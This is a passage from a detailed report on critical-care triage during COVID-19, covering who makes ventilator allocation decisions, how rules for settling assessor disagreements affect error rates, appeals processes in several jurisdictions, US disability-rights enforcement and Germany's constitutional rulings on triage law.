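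The San Diego planners wanted the officer to be a senior critical-care physician, working alone or with a second physician or nurse experienced in acute care. Hospitals with few specialists could consult others by video. The county trained its officers in online exercises, where more than 70 participants at a time worked through five practice cases. One exercise exposed a problem in the protocol, and the planners corrected it before any hospital had to use the protocol.

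### Countries that left the decision with the treating team

Many triage guides did not separate roles as New York's did. *Developing a Thai national critical care allocation guideline during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Marshall, Archer and colleagues, 2021) compared 11 guides from seven countries and the World Health Organization. Those from Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Belgium and Germany gave the decision to the team of professionals caring for the patient. The Austrian and WHO guides named an intensive-care specialist. Only the New York and Pittsburgh guides called for a triage officer or committee.

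Most of the guides that relied on the treating team told it to consult someone else. In Switzerland this was an ethics committee, while the Belgian and German guides suggested technical experts or the patient's family doctor. Consultation adds an outside view while still drawing on the knowledge of people who have examined the patient. But the treating doctors still have to refuse their own patients, which is the conflict that worried the New York Task Force.

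Thailand's planners considered a triage team, but under the Medical Profession Act of 1982, only the attending physician can make decisions about a patient's prognosis and treatment. Marshall and colleagues first proposed a three-member triage committee to advise that physician. After consulting doctors, lawyers, religious leaders and civil-society groups, they enlarged it to five members, including people from outside health care, and renamed it the Patient Review Committee because "triage" can sound negative to Thais.

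The committee could share the burden of a decision, but the physician still made it. Two intensive-care doctors told the planners in interviews that many colleagues were reluctant to withdraw treatment unless the patient had agreed beforehand. A physician who felt that way could decline to follow the committee's advice to remove a ventilator. No one learned how often that would happen, because new infections in Thailand fell to fewer than three a day in June 2020 and the planners put the guideline's formal endorsement on hold.

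### Three rules for settling disagreements

In New York, if the attending physician and the triage officer or committee disagree, the officer or committee decides and does not need the attending physician's agreement.

In Ontario's framework, a second physician checks the first one's estimate to confirm its accuracy and reduce the effect of bias. The hospital withholds critical care only if both agree that the patient doesn't qualify. Downar and colleagues hoped physicians would normally reach a consensus, but when they can't, the more optimistic prognosis applies. In the earlier example of two physicians on either side of the 50 percent threshold, the lower estimate applies, so the patient keeps her priority.

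This lets either physician block a refusal. If one of them is the treating doctor, the rule restores much of the influence that New York takes from her, because she can protect her patient just by holding to a hopeful estimate.

Germany's Infection Protection Act used a majority rule to settle disagreements between doctors about triage. Section 5c required doctors to allocate scarce intensive care according to patients' current and short-term chances of survival. According to Alpmann Schmidt's *Triage-Regelungen verfassungswidrig* (2026), a case note for law students, two specialists practicing in intensive care, each with several years' experience of it, had to assess the patients independently and agree. If they disagreed, they called in a third specialist to create a majority. The Federal Constitutional Court struck the section down in 2025 for infringing doctors' occupational freedom,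 as the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025) reports. The voting rule is still a useful comparison because it favors neither acceptance nor refusal.

### How the rules change the number of errors

A patient is eligible here if correct assessments would qualify her for a ventilator. Suppose each assessor wrongly refuses 20 percent of eligible patients, and the assessors' errors are independent.

If each assessor independently wrongs 20 percent of eligible patients by refusing them, the Ontario rule wrongly refuses 4 percent, because both physicians must make the mistake (0.2 × 0.2). The German rule wrongly refuses 10.4 percent. The first two specialists both make the mistake in 4 percent of cases. They disagree in 32 percent (2 × 0.2 × 0.8), and the third specialist sides with the mistaken one in a fifth of those, which adds 6.4 percent.

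Suppose each assessor also wrongly accepts an ineligible patient 20 percent of the time. Under the Ontario rule, a correct refusal requires both physicians to be right, which happens in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of cases. The other 36 percent of ineligible patients are wrongly accepted. Under the German rule, the error rate is again 10.4 percent.

| Rule | Eligible patients wrongly refused | Ineligible patients wrongly accepted |
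|---|---|---|
| One assessor | 20% | 20% |
| Ontario: both must agree to refuse | 4% | 36% |
| Germany: two, then a third if they differ | 10.4% | 10.4% |

For any error rate *p*, the Ontario rule wrongly refuses *p*² of eligible patients and wrongly accepts 2*p* − *p*² of ineligible ones. Under the German rule, both rates are 3*p*² − 2*p*³. A New York committee of three that voted by majority would have the same error rates as the German rule.

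If half of 100 patients are eligible, one assessor makes 20 mistakes on average, 10 wrong acceptances and 10 wrong refusals. The Ontario rule also produces 20, but 18 are wrong acceptances and 2 are wrong refusals. The German rule produces about 10. The Ontario rule produces fewer total mistakes than the German rule only when more than 80 percent of patients are eligible.

Downar and colleagues had a good reason to accept this trade-off, since a patient wrongly refused a ventilator may die because of the refusal. But in a shortage, a wrongly accepted patient may take a ventilator that someone else needs. With 50 ventilators for these 100 patients, the Ontario rule would clear 66 people, 48 of them eligible. If the hospital then drew lots among the 66, about 36 eligible patients would get a ventilator. A single assessor would clear 50 people on average, 40 of them eligible. The German rule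 would also clear 50 on average, about 45 of them eligible.

Ontario's rule is meant to protect eligible patients, but it could leave more of them without a ventilator than a single triage officer would. This doesn't happen if the hospital has 66 ventilators, because 48 of the 50 eligible patients then receive treatment under the rule. The regional authority could also respond to the excess by moving to a stricter level of triage, but that would change who is eligible.

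Using more assessors also takes more staff time when staff are scarce. Ontario's rule requires two physicians for every patient. On these assumptions, the German rule would require a third specialist in about one case in three.

### Why a second opinion may repeat the first mistake

The low percentages depend on assessors making unrelated mistakes, but in triage many mistakes have a common cause. If the laboratory never measured a patient's bilirubin, every assessor who reads the chart lacks the same result. If a score overestimates deaths among Black patients, as SOFA did in the Chicago and St. Louis hospitals, a second physician who relies on it will overestimate them too. Doctors who trained in the same place may share a mistaken belief about how patients with a certain disability recover.

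The Ontario and German rules prevent fewer wrongful refusals when assessors make the same mistakes. Suppose, in the same example, that 10 percent of eligible patients have records so misleading that every assessor would refuse them, and that each assessor errs independently on about 11 percent of the rest. Each assessor still wrongly refuses 20 percent of eligible patients overall, but the Ontario rule now wrongly refuses about 11 percent instead of 4, and the German rule about 13 percent instead of 10.4. If the assessors shared all their mistakes, every rule would wrongly refuse 20 percent.

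Additional assessors can contribute more when they work independently. Germany required its specialists to assess patients independently. In Ontario, the second physician verifies an existing assessment and may settle on a number close to the first physician's estimate. A committee that only adds up SOFA points from one set of laboratory results gains even less from having several members, because they should all get the same total.

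### How often triage officers agree

Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, a statistic that allows for the agreement people would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two doctors agree on 80 percent of patients and would have agreed on 50 percent by chance, kappa is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

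Ontario planners drafted a triage protocol for pandemic influenza in 2006 that used SOFA and color categories, and New York later based its own system on it. In an early test, *A retrospective cohort pilot study to evaluate a triage tool* (Christian, Hamielec and colleagues, 2009) applied the protocol to the records of 234 patients from two intensive-care units. Four intensive-care specialists acted as triage officers after one hour of training. Two of them independently reviewed each patient who had passed the initial screening and assigned a color at admission, 48 hours and 120 hours, without knowing what happened to the patient afterwards. When they disagreed, the study's lead investigator scored the case as a third assessor without seeing their decisions.

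The researchers had decided in advance what success would look like: officers confident in at least 90 percent of their decisions, and a third assessment in fewer than 5 percent of cases. The officers were confident in 68.4 percent, and 54.9 percent of cases needed the third assessor. Agreement also fell as treatment went on:

| Time of decision | Kappa, hospital A | Kappa, hospital B |
|---|---|---|
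| Admission | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| 48 hours | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| 120 hours | 0.42 | 0.00 |

These results are surprising because the protocol was supposed to leave little to judgment, and the officers had the calculated SOFA scores in front of them. Three of the four had helped draft the protocol. They agreed well about whom to admit but much less at the reassessments, when a hospital would decide whether to take a ventilator away. Only 37 patients remained for the last assessment, so the kappas for 120 hours are imprecise, though the decline appears in both hospitals.

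Most of the disputes came from one pair of officers, who disagreed in 80 percent of their cases, compared with 28 percent for the other pair. The third assessor sided with the same officer in 45 of that pair's 47 disputes. The other officer was confident in only 46 percent of decisions, and was the only one of the four who didn't feel suited to triage and wouldn't volunteer for it in a pandemic. Christian and colleagues concluded that hospitals need to select officers carefully and train them thoroughly. But the third assessor had led the drafting of the protocol, so the officer he favored interpreted it more as he did, but wasn't necessarily right about the patients.

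An unusually severe or lenient triage officer would have very different effects under the three dispute rules. In New York, a patient's chance of getting a ventilator would depend on which officer was on duty. Under the German rule, colleagues would usually outvote the officer. Under Ontario's current rule, an officer's unusual severity would have no effect unless the second physician was also severe, but an unusually lenient officer would always prevail.

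The pilot also gives some idea of how much information is lost when the roles are separated. The officers worked from short electronic summaries with less detail than specialists normally have, and in 20.5 percent of cases they said they had too little data to form a clear clinical picture. More information would probably have helped, but someone has to collect it during a crisis, and a protocol that needs a lot of it is harder to use.

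Agreement between officers would not have made the decisions correct, because two officers who applied the rules perfectly would still have taken ventilators from some patients who recovered with ordinary treatment. Of the 93 patients whom the protocol would at some point have placed in the lowest category (blue), 30 survived to leave the hospital. Of the 7 who were blue at 120 hours, 5 survived. Christian and colleagues point out that fewer would have survived under the reduced care of a pandemic, and that the protocol aimed to favor patients likely to live two more years.

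### Whether a computerized algorithm makes doctors more consistent

*Development of an algorithm to aid triage decisions* (Ramos, Perondi and colleagues, 2016) tested whether a computer program could reduce disagreement at a large public hospital in São Paulo that was short of intensive-care beds even in normal times. A doctor answers four questions: whether the patient needs active treatment or only monitoring, how serious the patient's other illnesses are, how independent the patient was in daily life, and whether the patient is likely to survive, with or without severe disability. The program then applies fixed rules to assign a priority from 1 (highest) to 4.

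Nine senior physicians read 40 short case descriptions based on real patients. For each case, they assigned a priority by intuition and answered the four questions, without seeing the program's priority. Two physicians typically gave the same intuitive priority in 49 percent of cases, while the program calculated the same priority from both physicians' answers in 64 percent. Kappa, which adjusts for agreement expected by chance, was 0.51 for the intuitive priorities and 0.61 for the program's.

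The program made the physicians more consistent, but two of them still assigned the same patient different priority levels about a third of the time. The calculation is identical for everyone, so the remaining disagreement came from the answers they entered. They agreed well about the need for treatment (kappa 0.77), other illnesses (0.74) and independence in daily life (0.84), and least about prognosis (0.52). The designers had expected this and gave prognosis little weight in the final priority.

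Disagreement about prognosis is a problem for Ontario's later framework, which bases triage almost entirely on prognosis. If physicians there disagreed as much as those in São Paulo, they would often need the rule that favors the more optimistic estimate. The question that produced the most agreement was how much help patients need in daily life, but disability advocates in Ontario objected to judging patients by this measure. Relying on such facts can make triage more consistent without making it fairer.

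Consistent priorities can still be inaccurate. Ramos and colleagues compared the program's priorities and those set by intuition with the priorities of two investigators who had read the patients' full records, including what happened to them. The program's priorities came somewhat closer, with a median kappa of 0.72 against 0.62 for intuition, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Agreement may also have been higher on the vignettes than it would be on a ward, since everyone read the same tidy summary without time pressure.

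The physicians also said whether they would give each patient the last intensive-care bed. They would have admitted 84 percent of the cases that the program ranked highest and 17 percent of those it ranked lowest. So in about one in six cases at either end of the scale, a physician's choice went against the program's priority. The physicians hadn't seen the program's output, so these choices were not overrides, and some physicians might have changed their minds if they had seen it.

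Doctors' real decisions followed the priorities even less closely. Among 603 requests for intensive care at the hospital, 65 percent of patients with the highest priority got a bed, compared with 52 percent of those with the lowest. The doctors deciding these requests didn't see the program's output either.

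## Appeals by patients and limits set by courts and civil-rights law

Patients may object to a triage decision even when all their doctors agree on it, so many protocols let them appeal to have someone else review it. Most appeals can correct only mistakes in applying the protocol. A patient who thinks the protocol itself is unfair has to go to a regulator, a legislature or a court, and none of them is likely to act while she still needs a ventilator.

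### Appeals in California and Maryland

*Allocation of Scarce Critical Resources under Crisis Standards of Care* (Black, Buhr and colleagues, 2020) sets out a triage policy for the University of California's hospitals. Patients and families can't appeal triage decisions themselves. An appeal can come from the attending physician, or from a nurse, respiratory therapist or social worker who is caring for the patient and has consulted the attending physician. Staff give the family a written explanation of the triage decision and the appeals process, and the physician should consider the family's concerns when deciding whether to appeal.

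The only ground for an appeal is that the triage officer did not follow the policy, for example by adding up the score incorrectly. A review committee recalculates the score and checks for itself whether the patient has a catastrophic condition, meaning one that kills about 90 percent of patients or more. The committee should ideally finish within 30 minutes of the request.

The committee reviews some decisions without an appeal. It examines every proposed reallocation before staff take a ventilator away. It also reviews every triage decision about patients who can't decide for themselves and have nobody to decide for them, because these patients have no relative who could ask a doctor to appeal.

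Daugherty-Biddison, Gwon and colleagues (2017), in *Maryland Framework for the Allocation of Scarce Life-sustaining Medical Resources*, instead proposed barring appeals of first allocations. They considered such appeals unworkable because triage officers would have to decide very quickly while many other people waited, and they expected the rest of the triage team to catch occasional miscalculations.

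Before staff withdraw a ventilator to reallocate it, they must inform the attending physician and the patient or whoever makes decisions for her. Any of them may appeal immediately to a hospital committee that is independent of the triage team. The committee has at least five members, such as the chief medical officer, a lawyer, the chair of the ethics committee and an off-duty triage officer, and three are enough to decide. Both sides state their grounds, and the committee's decision is final.

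| | University of California | Maryland |
|---|---|---|
| Who may appeal | Attending physician or another clinician caring for the patient | Patient, her representative or attending physician |
| Refusal of a first allocation | Appeal possible | No appeal |
| Withdrawal for reallocation | Automatic review | Appeal possible |
| Time allowed | Ideally 30 minutes | No fixed limit, but fast enough to avoid harm |

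Maryland's special treatment of ventilator withdrawal partly reflects public opinion. The planners held 15 forums with 324 residents and professionals, and many participants rejected the experts' view that withdrawing a ventilator is ethically the same as withholding one.

The planners wanted the governor to make the framework mandatory. The state's attorney general had advised that clinicians at private hospitals would then in effect be acting for the state, so the constitutional right to due process, or fair procedure, would apply to their decisions. The attorney general thought a reallocation process would meet this requirement if it had clear criteria, an independent triage officer, notice to the patient and, "if feasible", a rapid appeal.

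A Maryland patient can appeal without a doctor's cooperation, but she or her family must understand the decision and respond immediately. California's automatic reviews take up the committee's time even when nobody objects, but they protect a patient whose relatives are absent, speak little English or are reluctant to challenge a doctor.

### Treatment during an appeal

A patient with respiratory failure may not survive even a short review without breathing support. Under both policies, staff stabilize new patients as usual, with a breathing tube if necessary, until the triage officer has assessed them. Maryland's planners wanted that first assessment to take no more than 90 minutes. Patients already on a ventilator stay on it while a decision to withdraw it is reviewed.

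Anantham, Chai-Lim and colleagues (2020), in *Operationalization of critical care triage during a pandemic surge*, recommended a slower appeals process after reviewing the literature for hospitals in Singapore. Physicians or the patient's family could appeal, and a committee would check whether the triage officer had applied the criteria correctly and issue a binding decision within about a day. A patient who needed intensive care immediately could receive it during the review, on the explicit understanding that staff might withdraw it if the appeal failed.

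The average number of ventilators in use by patients awaiting a decision on an appeal equals the number of appeals per day multiplied by the length of each review in days. If 12 patients a day appeal and each review takes a full day, they occupy 12 ventilators on average. If each review takes 30 minutes, they occupy an average of 0.25. The New York City hospital system described earlier would have started triage with about 13 ventilators left, so day-long reviews could have used up nearly all of them.

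If a patient is put on a ventilator while an appeal is pending and the appeal fails, staff must withdraw the ventilator, when they could have refused it at the start. Many of Maryland's forum participants considered withdrawal worse than refusal.

A second level of appeal adds time. Marshall and colleagues presented a two-step process to Thai doctors, lawyers and community groups. Patients, relatives or legal representatives could appeal immediately, and a review committee could then settle the dispute by majority vote. The second step gives patients another chance to correct a mistake, but someone else may need the ventilator during both steps.

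### Challenging a decision and challenging the rule

Suppose a triage officer in Maryland decides to give a pneumonia patient's ventilator to someone else. Her SOFA score of 12 counts as 3 points there, while a score of 11 would count as 2. If her creatinine result came from another patient's blood sample, her husband can appeal, and the corrected score might let her keep the ventilator.

If the result is accurate but reflects old kidney damage, the committee will recalculate the score and get 12 again. The husband is not allowed to argue that the framework is defective or that his wife should be an exception to it. California's committee could not hear a challenge to the scoring rules either. Neither process could correct SOFA's tendency to overestimate deaths among Black patients, because each patient's score would be calculated correctly.

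There are good reasons for these limits. If every hospital committee could reconsider the criteria, patients with the same condition might get different results in different hospitals. A successful appeal may also take a ventilator from the next patient in line, who has no part in the hearing.

The framework is less objective than Daugherty-Biddison and colleagues suggested. They argued that an appeal would have little to examine because the framework used measurable clinical data and age and gave officers no vague discretion. But it adds 3 points if a severe chronic illness is likely to kill the patient within a year, and its list of such illnesses is only a guide. Adding those points therefore requires a judgment about prognosis, the question on which the São Paulo physicians agreed least. They change the total as much as moving from the lowest SOFA band to the highest, so a family could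 reasonably want a second opinion.

After triage decisions have been made, reviewers can look for faults in the protocol itself. New York's guidelines add such reviews to the limited appeals described earlier, according to Han and Koch. Reviewers periodically examine all cases to check whether officers followed the guidelines and to improve future decisions.

In Maryland, a committee appointed by the governor would examine triage decisions from across the state. It could not reopen an individual appeal, but it could change the scoring rules for every hospital if data showed that a change would save more lives. California's policy calls for tracking deaths and illness by race, sex, location and socioeconomic status. This could help reveal errors that affect one group, but neither state's process would help the patients whose cases revealed the problem.

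### Why Ontario's protocol had no appeal

Ontario's advisers first doubted that appeals could work and later recommended them, but the protocol that hospitals received did not include them. The main public account, *The Ford Government's January 13, 2021 Critical Care Triage Protocol* (2021), comes from a critic, the AODA Alliance. It reproduces parts of several drafts along with the objections of the Alliance, a disability coalition that also criticized the province's risk calculator.

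In a summer 2020 draft, the Bioethics Table wrote that a formal appeals process "may not be feasible or appropriate" because staff would have to assess critically ill patients rapidly in an overtaxed hospital. The group then asked disability advocates how a fair process could work under that pressure.

The Alliance proposed an appeals process in August. A patient or relative could start an appeal by email, by phone or by telling a nurse in charge. An independent person would check the record for errors and send the case back to the triage team if there were any. If the team still refused critical care, a second team would assess the patient from the beginning without seeing the first team's ratings, and the more favorable assessment would apply. If both teams refused, the patient could go to a judge or an independent tribunal, with free legal representation.

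The second assessment would protect eligible patients from wrongful refusal, but it would also approve more ineligible ones, much like Ontario's rule for cases where two physicians disagree. Only patients who appealed would benefit. It would also require a second trained team and possibly a judge when the hospital was already short of staff, so the Alliance's proposal addressed fairness more than capacity.

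In September 2020 the Bioethics Table recommended a simpler appeals process. It now held that due process required an opportunity to appeal. Regional or provincial committees would hear cases by phone, by video or in person, and three members could decide by majority vote. Sharing a committee would spare small hospitals from setting up their own. The Bioethics Table also suggested separate procedures for refusals and withdrawals, since a patient who has been refused critical care cannot wait as long for an answer as one whose care may be withdrawn.

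A later draft apparently provided for appeals outside the hospital. Andrew Baker, a member of the province's critical-care command center, wrote to hospitals that the revised version no longer referred to an external appeals committee or required a triage team. The protocol sent out in January 2021 gave patients no way to appeal. It called for due process in general terms and suggested random selection when physicians could not agree about a patient. The framework that Downar and colleagues published in 2022 instead settles such disagreements in the patient's favor.

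According to the Alliance, nobody explained publicly why the appeals process was removed. Its strongest objection was that patients and families had no right to provide information before any appeal, even though doctors had to use the Clinical Frailty Scale, the measure of daily independence described earlier, for some patients. A daughter is likely to know more about how well her father manages at home than an emergency doctor who has just met him.

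Consulting a patient's family might take only a few minutes, so lack of time is a much weaker argument against it than against a court hearing. Ontario never put its triage protocol into effect, so its hospitals never tested whether they could handle appeals during a surge.

### What federal civil-rights officials obtained from the states

American disability groups could challenge the wording of state triage plans without waiting for a hospital to refuse someone a ventilator. They complained to the Office for Civil Rights, the part of the US health department that enforces laws against discrimination in health care. These laws include Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act and Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act, which prohibit disability discrimination, and the Age Discrimination Act.

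On April 8, 2020, the civil-rights office of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2020) announced that it had closed its review of Alabama after the state removed its ventilator rationing guidelines. This was the office's first enforcement action since it reminded hospitals and states that civil-rights laws still applied during the emergency. Pennsylvania revised its guidelines later that month.

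Tennessee followed in June. HHS announced in *OCR Resolves Complaint with Tennessee After it Revises its Triage Plans* (2020) that the state had changed its criteria so that they did not discriminate by disability or age. The complaint, as described in *New OCR Settlement On COVID-19 Triage Criteria Increases Disability Protections* by the disability-rights group Not Dead Yet, was that the old plan would have disqualified people with advanced neuromuscular disease, metastatic cancer, traumatic brain injury or dementia from getting a ventilator. It was one of nearly a dozen complaints by the Center for Public Representation, a legal advocacy group, and its partners, according to the Center's *Resolution of Federal Complaint Filed by CPR and Partners Sets National Precedent* (2020).

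Tennessee replaced categorical exclusions with individual assessments. A doctor could still conclude that a woman with metastatic cancer was unlikely to survive her pneumonia, but would need evidence about her beyond the diagnosis. The state also agreed that hospitals should not give a patient lower priority because her age or disability meant she would need more resources or need them for longer.

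The second change may lead to more deaths in some shortages. Suppose one patient needs a ventilator for 20 days because of a disability, while two others need it for 10 days each, one after the other, and all three are equally likely to survive with it. Choosing the two shorter treatments would save more people on average. Tennessee's revised plan rules out that reasoning when the difference in treatment time comes from disability.

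Officials allowed some uses of age. The Network for Public Health Law's *Legal Issues Underlying Key Decisions Regarding Scarce Resources* (2021) explains that their guidance favored individual assessments of clinical factors, "which may include age". A doctor might therefore consider how age affects one patient's prognosis, but a plan could not refuse everyone over 80. It is less clear whether a formula that gives every patient points for age, such as the one Hermsen and colleagues proposed, would count as an individual assessment. The Network also cites advice the office gave Arizona in May 2021 on protecting patients from age and disability discrimination.

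The Alabama, Pennsylvania and Tennessee cases ended without a court ruling when the states revised or withdrew their plans. They indicate what federal officials were prepared to enforce in 2020, but a judge might have interpreted the law differently.

### Adjusting a score for a disability

Tennessee's revised plan also called for reasonable modifications to SOFA and similar tools when doctors needed them to score a disabled patient accurately. The Glasgow Coma Scale, which supplies SOFA's points for the brain, shows why they can be necessary. It gives 1 to 4 points for opening the eyes, 1 to 5 for speech and 1 to 6 for movement.

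A man with cerebral palsy who has never been able to speak might arrive with pneumonia, fully awake and able to follow instructions. He would get 4 points for his eyes, 1 for speech and 6 for movement, a total of 11 instead of the normal 15. SOFA would then add 2 points for impaired brain function. If his other organs accounted for 6 points, his total of 8 would put him in the yellow category in New York's system. Without the 2 points for his lifelong disability, he would be in the red category.

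Title II requires state and local governments to make reasonable modifications to their policies when necessary to avoid disability discrimination, unless the change would fundamentally alter the service. A triage officer at a public hospital who corrects the man's score departs from the printed rule but isn't exercising personal discretion, because leaving the 2 points in place could be unlawful. The correction is meant to measure his present illness accurately, whereas Pittsburgh's policy subtracted a point for residents of disadvantaged neighborhoods to raise their priority for another reason.

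A committee that only checks the arithmetic would still find that 8 was the correct total. But if the written protocol includes the modification, an officer who fails to make it has misapplied the protocol, and the patient has grounds to appeal even under California's narrow rules.

The size of the correction is sometimes harder to determine. Chronic kidney disease can also count as a disability, so the hypothetical pneumonia patient might ask the officer to disregard her long-standing high creatinine. But unlike the man's inability to speak, damaged kidneys may reduce her chance of surviving pneumonia, so removing every kidney point could make her prognosis look better than it is. The officer would need evidence about how much her kidney disease affects short-term survival, and might have little time to find it.

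### Germany's two constitutional rulings

Unlike the American groups, German disability advocates had no triage law to challenge. People with severe disabilities feared that doctors would disadvantage them if COVID-19 filled the intensive-care units, so they complained to the Federal Constitutional Court about the lack of protection. In December 2021 the court ruled that the legislature had to actively protect disabled people in such a shortage. It based this duty on the ban on disability discrimination in the Basic Law, Germany's constitution.

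Parliament responded by adding section 5c to the Infection Protection Act in December 2022. As the Library of Congress describes it, the section applied only to shortages caused at least partly by a communicable disease. Doctors could consider only a patient's current and short-term chance of survival, and could not count disability, age or frailty against them. The section also set up the voting procedure for specialists described earlier and required doctors to document their decisions.

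Section 5c also prohibited reallocation, so doctors could not take an intensive-care resource from one patient to give it to another with a better chance of survival. New York's reassessments would have been illegal under this rule. Maryland's attorney general, by contrast, had warned that without reallocation, patients with good prospects would die while others used ventilators that were unlikely to save them. The German rule spares patients the fear of losing a ventilator, but it favors those who fall ill before the shortage becomes severe.

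Fourteen doctors, supported by the Marburger Bund, a doctors' union, challenged the section. They argued that it violated their freedom of conscience and their freedom to practice their occupation. The court rejected the first argument because the doctors had described their work in general rather than specific treatment decisions. It accepted the second in an order dated September 23, 2025, and published on November 4.

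The court reasoned that occupational freedom includes a doctor's freedom to choose an appropriate treatment and decide how to carry it out. A law may restrict that freedom only if it meets the constitution's requirements for procedure and content. Section 5c failed the procedural requirement because the federal parliament had no power to regulate triage, which the Basic Law leaves to the 16 states. Two of the eight judges dissented.

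Having reached that conclusion, the court did not examine the content of the law. It therefore did not decide whether short-term survival was a sound criterion, whether the ban on reallocation was justified, or whether doctors' occupational freedom outweighed patients' protection from discrimination. The Deutscher Behindertenrat, a national council of disability organizations, maintains that this freedom must give way when the two conflict, a view the ruling neither confirms nor contradicts.

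The annulment was retroactive, so German law treats section 5c as if it had never been in force. The duty from the 2021 ruling remains, and the court mentioned two ways to fulfill it. The federal parliament could try to protect patients through the civil law on treatment contracts, although it had said when passing section 5c that it did not want to do so. Otherwise, each state could pass its own triage law.

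Pressure on the states began immediately. In *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), the federal and state disability commissioners urged them on November 6 to agree quickly on uniform rules. Berlin's government told the state parliament on November 24 that it would work with the other states toward a coordinated law (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, 2025).

In *Triage-Regelungen des Infektionsschutzgesetzes für verfassungswidrig erklärt* (2025), Catrin Wahlen, a Green member of Berlin's parliament, asked the government what the states had agreed on and when a bill would be ready. The government replied on December 16 that the states were still discussing whether and how to act together, including at the conference of health ministers. It said that all 16 states needed the same rules, but gave no timetable and no details of a draft. Wahlen also asked which rules applied in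 the meantime, and the government answered only that Berlin had no triage situation at present.

In January 2026 the center-right group in Bremen's parliament proposed that Bremen act without waiting for the other states. Its motion, *Menschenwürde garantieren* (CDU-Fraktion in der Bremischen Bürgerschaft, 2026), called on the state government to draft a binding rule without delay and to issue an interim one until uniform standards existed. Doctors would remain free to decide within clear legal limits, and the government would report on its progress within six months of the motion's adoption.

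## Who made the decisions when hospitals ran short

The triage officers, second assessors and appeals committees described so far have no role until a protocol is in effect. American and Canadian authorities seldom activated one during COVID-19. Hospitals still ran short of machines, beds and nurses, and it was usually bedside doctors who chose between patients.

### New York in spring 2020

In early April 2020, New York State had 2,200 ventilators left in its stockpile, which Governor Andrew Cuomo estimated would last about six days. A reporter asked him how the state would decide who got one if there were too few. According to Michigan Public's *Ventilator Shortages Loom As States Ponder Rules For Rationing* (2020), he said he didn't want to think about it, then added, "There's no protocol." *No protocol and no liability* recounts that a health department spokesperson also said the state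 had no guidelines.

The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law wrote the 2015 guidelines, which had the health department's name on the title page. Howard Zucker, the state health commissioner, was listed first among the Task Force's members. The Task Force had advised that the guidelines would work best if the governor or the commissioner formally directed hospitals to follow them, but neither did.

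The president of the state medical society suggested on April 2 that hospitals use the guidelines anyway. He said some emergency physicians were already hearing the equivalent of "Use your best judgement. You're on your own."

According to Martin Strosberg, a professor emeritus of bioethics, a planning team at Ellis Hospital in Schenectady adapted the guidelines in a few weeks, presented them openly to staff and made them official policy. The policy included an independent triage committee and a numerical score, but the hospital could apply it only after the state acted. Ellis never ran out of ventilators, beds or staff, so its doctors didn't have to ration without the committee.

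Hospitals in New York City were under much greater strain. *COVID-19 and Clinical Ethics* (Fins, 2023) describes the surge at a large Manhattan hospital where Fins chaired the ethics committee. The hospital expanded from 100 intensive-care beds to 230. At one point it had only three days' supply of fluid for dialysis, which cleans the blood of patients whose kidneys have failed. The kidney specialists asked the ethics service whether to give full dialysis to the patients most likely to survive or a reduced amount to more people. The service recommended the reduced amount while the hospital looked for more fluid. Fins, who also served on the state Task Force, estimates that in six weeks the ethicists gave advice about 2,500 times on groups of patients or hospital policy.

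A doctor and ethicist at a public hospital in the Bronx told Fins and other bioethicists that staff there had mostly stopped attempting resuscitation when a patient had no chance of surviving, even without a do-not-resuscitate order. Staff had also withdrawn life-sustaining treatment, and he cited the 2015 guidelines as support. He called the withdrawals "acknowledgment of reality, not a true triage," and there is no triage officer in his account. The guidelines therefore influenced some decisions to end life support even though the state had never activated them.

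### Informal rationing in other hospitals

*US Clinicians’ Experiences and Perspectives on Resource Limitation and Patient Care* (Butler, Wong and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews with 61 clinicians in 15 states during April and May 2020. None said their hospital had moved to crisis care, but some had chosen which patients would receive life-saving treatment, typically based on age and other illnesses.

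Several of these choices involved dialysis. A dialysis machine can serve more patients if staff shorten or postpone sessions, and some kidney specialists did both. One clinician in the Northeast said, "Everybody gets a little bit of bad care." Sharing wasn't always enough. A clinician in the South recalled that an intensive-care team with five or six candidates gave dialysis to a 35-year-old who had no other illnesses. At a hospital on the Pacific coast, the chief medical officer went on rounds with the treating doctors and chose one patient out of three. The clinician who described this considered it rationing and "pretty arbitrary."

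Most of the others avoided the word "rationing". One doctor argued that deciding a particular patient was "clearly not going to make it" was practicing medicine, while refusing dialysis to all 80-year-olds under a committee's criteria would be rationing. The first decision takes more account of the individual, but it also allocates a scarce resource when the dialysis machine then goes to someone else.

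Some of these clinicians worked in hospitals that kept their triage plans private. One asked administrators for the plan several times but could not get a copy. That clinician then wrote a protocol, which the division sent to the administrators, but it never got a real response. Other clinicians treated patients more aggressively than usual because they feared that stopping would look like rationing.

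A clinician quoted in *Addressing clinician moral distress* believed that proposed age limits had led to undertreatment of older patients, even though the limits never took effect.

The interviews show that informal rationing happened, but not how common it was. Butler's team recruited participants partly through colleagues' referrals, and about three in five worked on the Pacific coast. The interviews also did not test whether the patients doctors chose were the ones most likely to benefit.

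### How the decision returned to the bedside

If nobody declares a crisis, the attending physician still decides what to offer each patient, and no one has the job of ranking patients across the hospital. Suppose the invented pneumonia patient arrives at a New York hospital in April 2020. No triage officer assigns her a color. Her doctor knows that few ventilators are left, considers whether one would help her, and may conclude that she is too sick to benefit. That refusal looks like an ordinary medical judgment, whereas under the guidelines the stated reasons would have been the shortage and her score.

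No triage officer made a decision that the patient's husband could appeal. The Center for HIV Law and Policy noted that neither the state nor a private party could enforce the guidelines in court, so he couldn't force the hospital to follow them either.

New York also made it harder to sue. A law enacted in early April 2020 protected health workers and hospitals from civil and criminal liability for harm resulting from the COVID-19 crisis. It made exceptions for gross negligence and intentional misconduct, but decisions resulting from a shortage of staff or resources did not count as either. *No protocol and no liability* argues that this left patients dependent on hospitals' own appeals processes, and cites a survey in which fewer than 70 percent of hospitals had one.

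The lack of a declaration also affects which patients bear the shortage. Diane Hoffmann, a law professor quoted by Michigan Public, said that doctors who took a ventilator from a patient who was doing relatively well would normally face civil or criminal liability. Without a declaration's legal protection, doctors are likely to leave patients on the ventilators they already have. The shortage then affects people who arrive later, and treatments such as dialysis that staff can reduce without disconnecting anyone. New York's liability law might have protected a doctor who reallocated a ventilator, but Fins reports that clinicians found it ambiguous about critical care and resuscitation.

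### States that declared crisis standards

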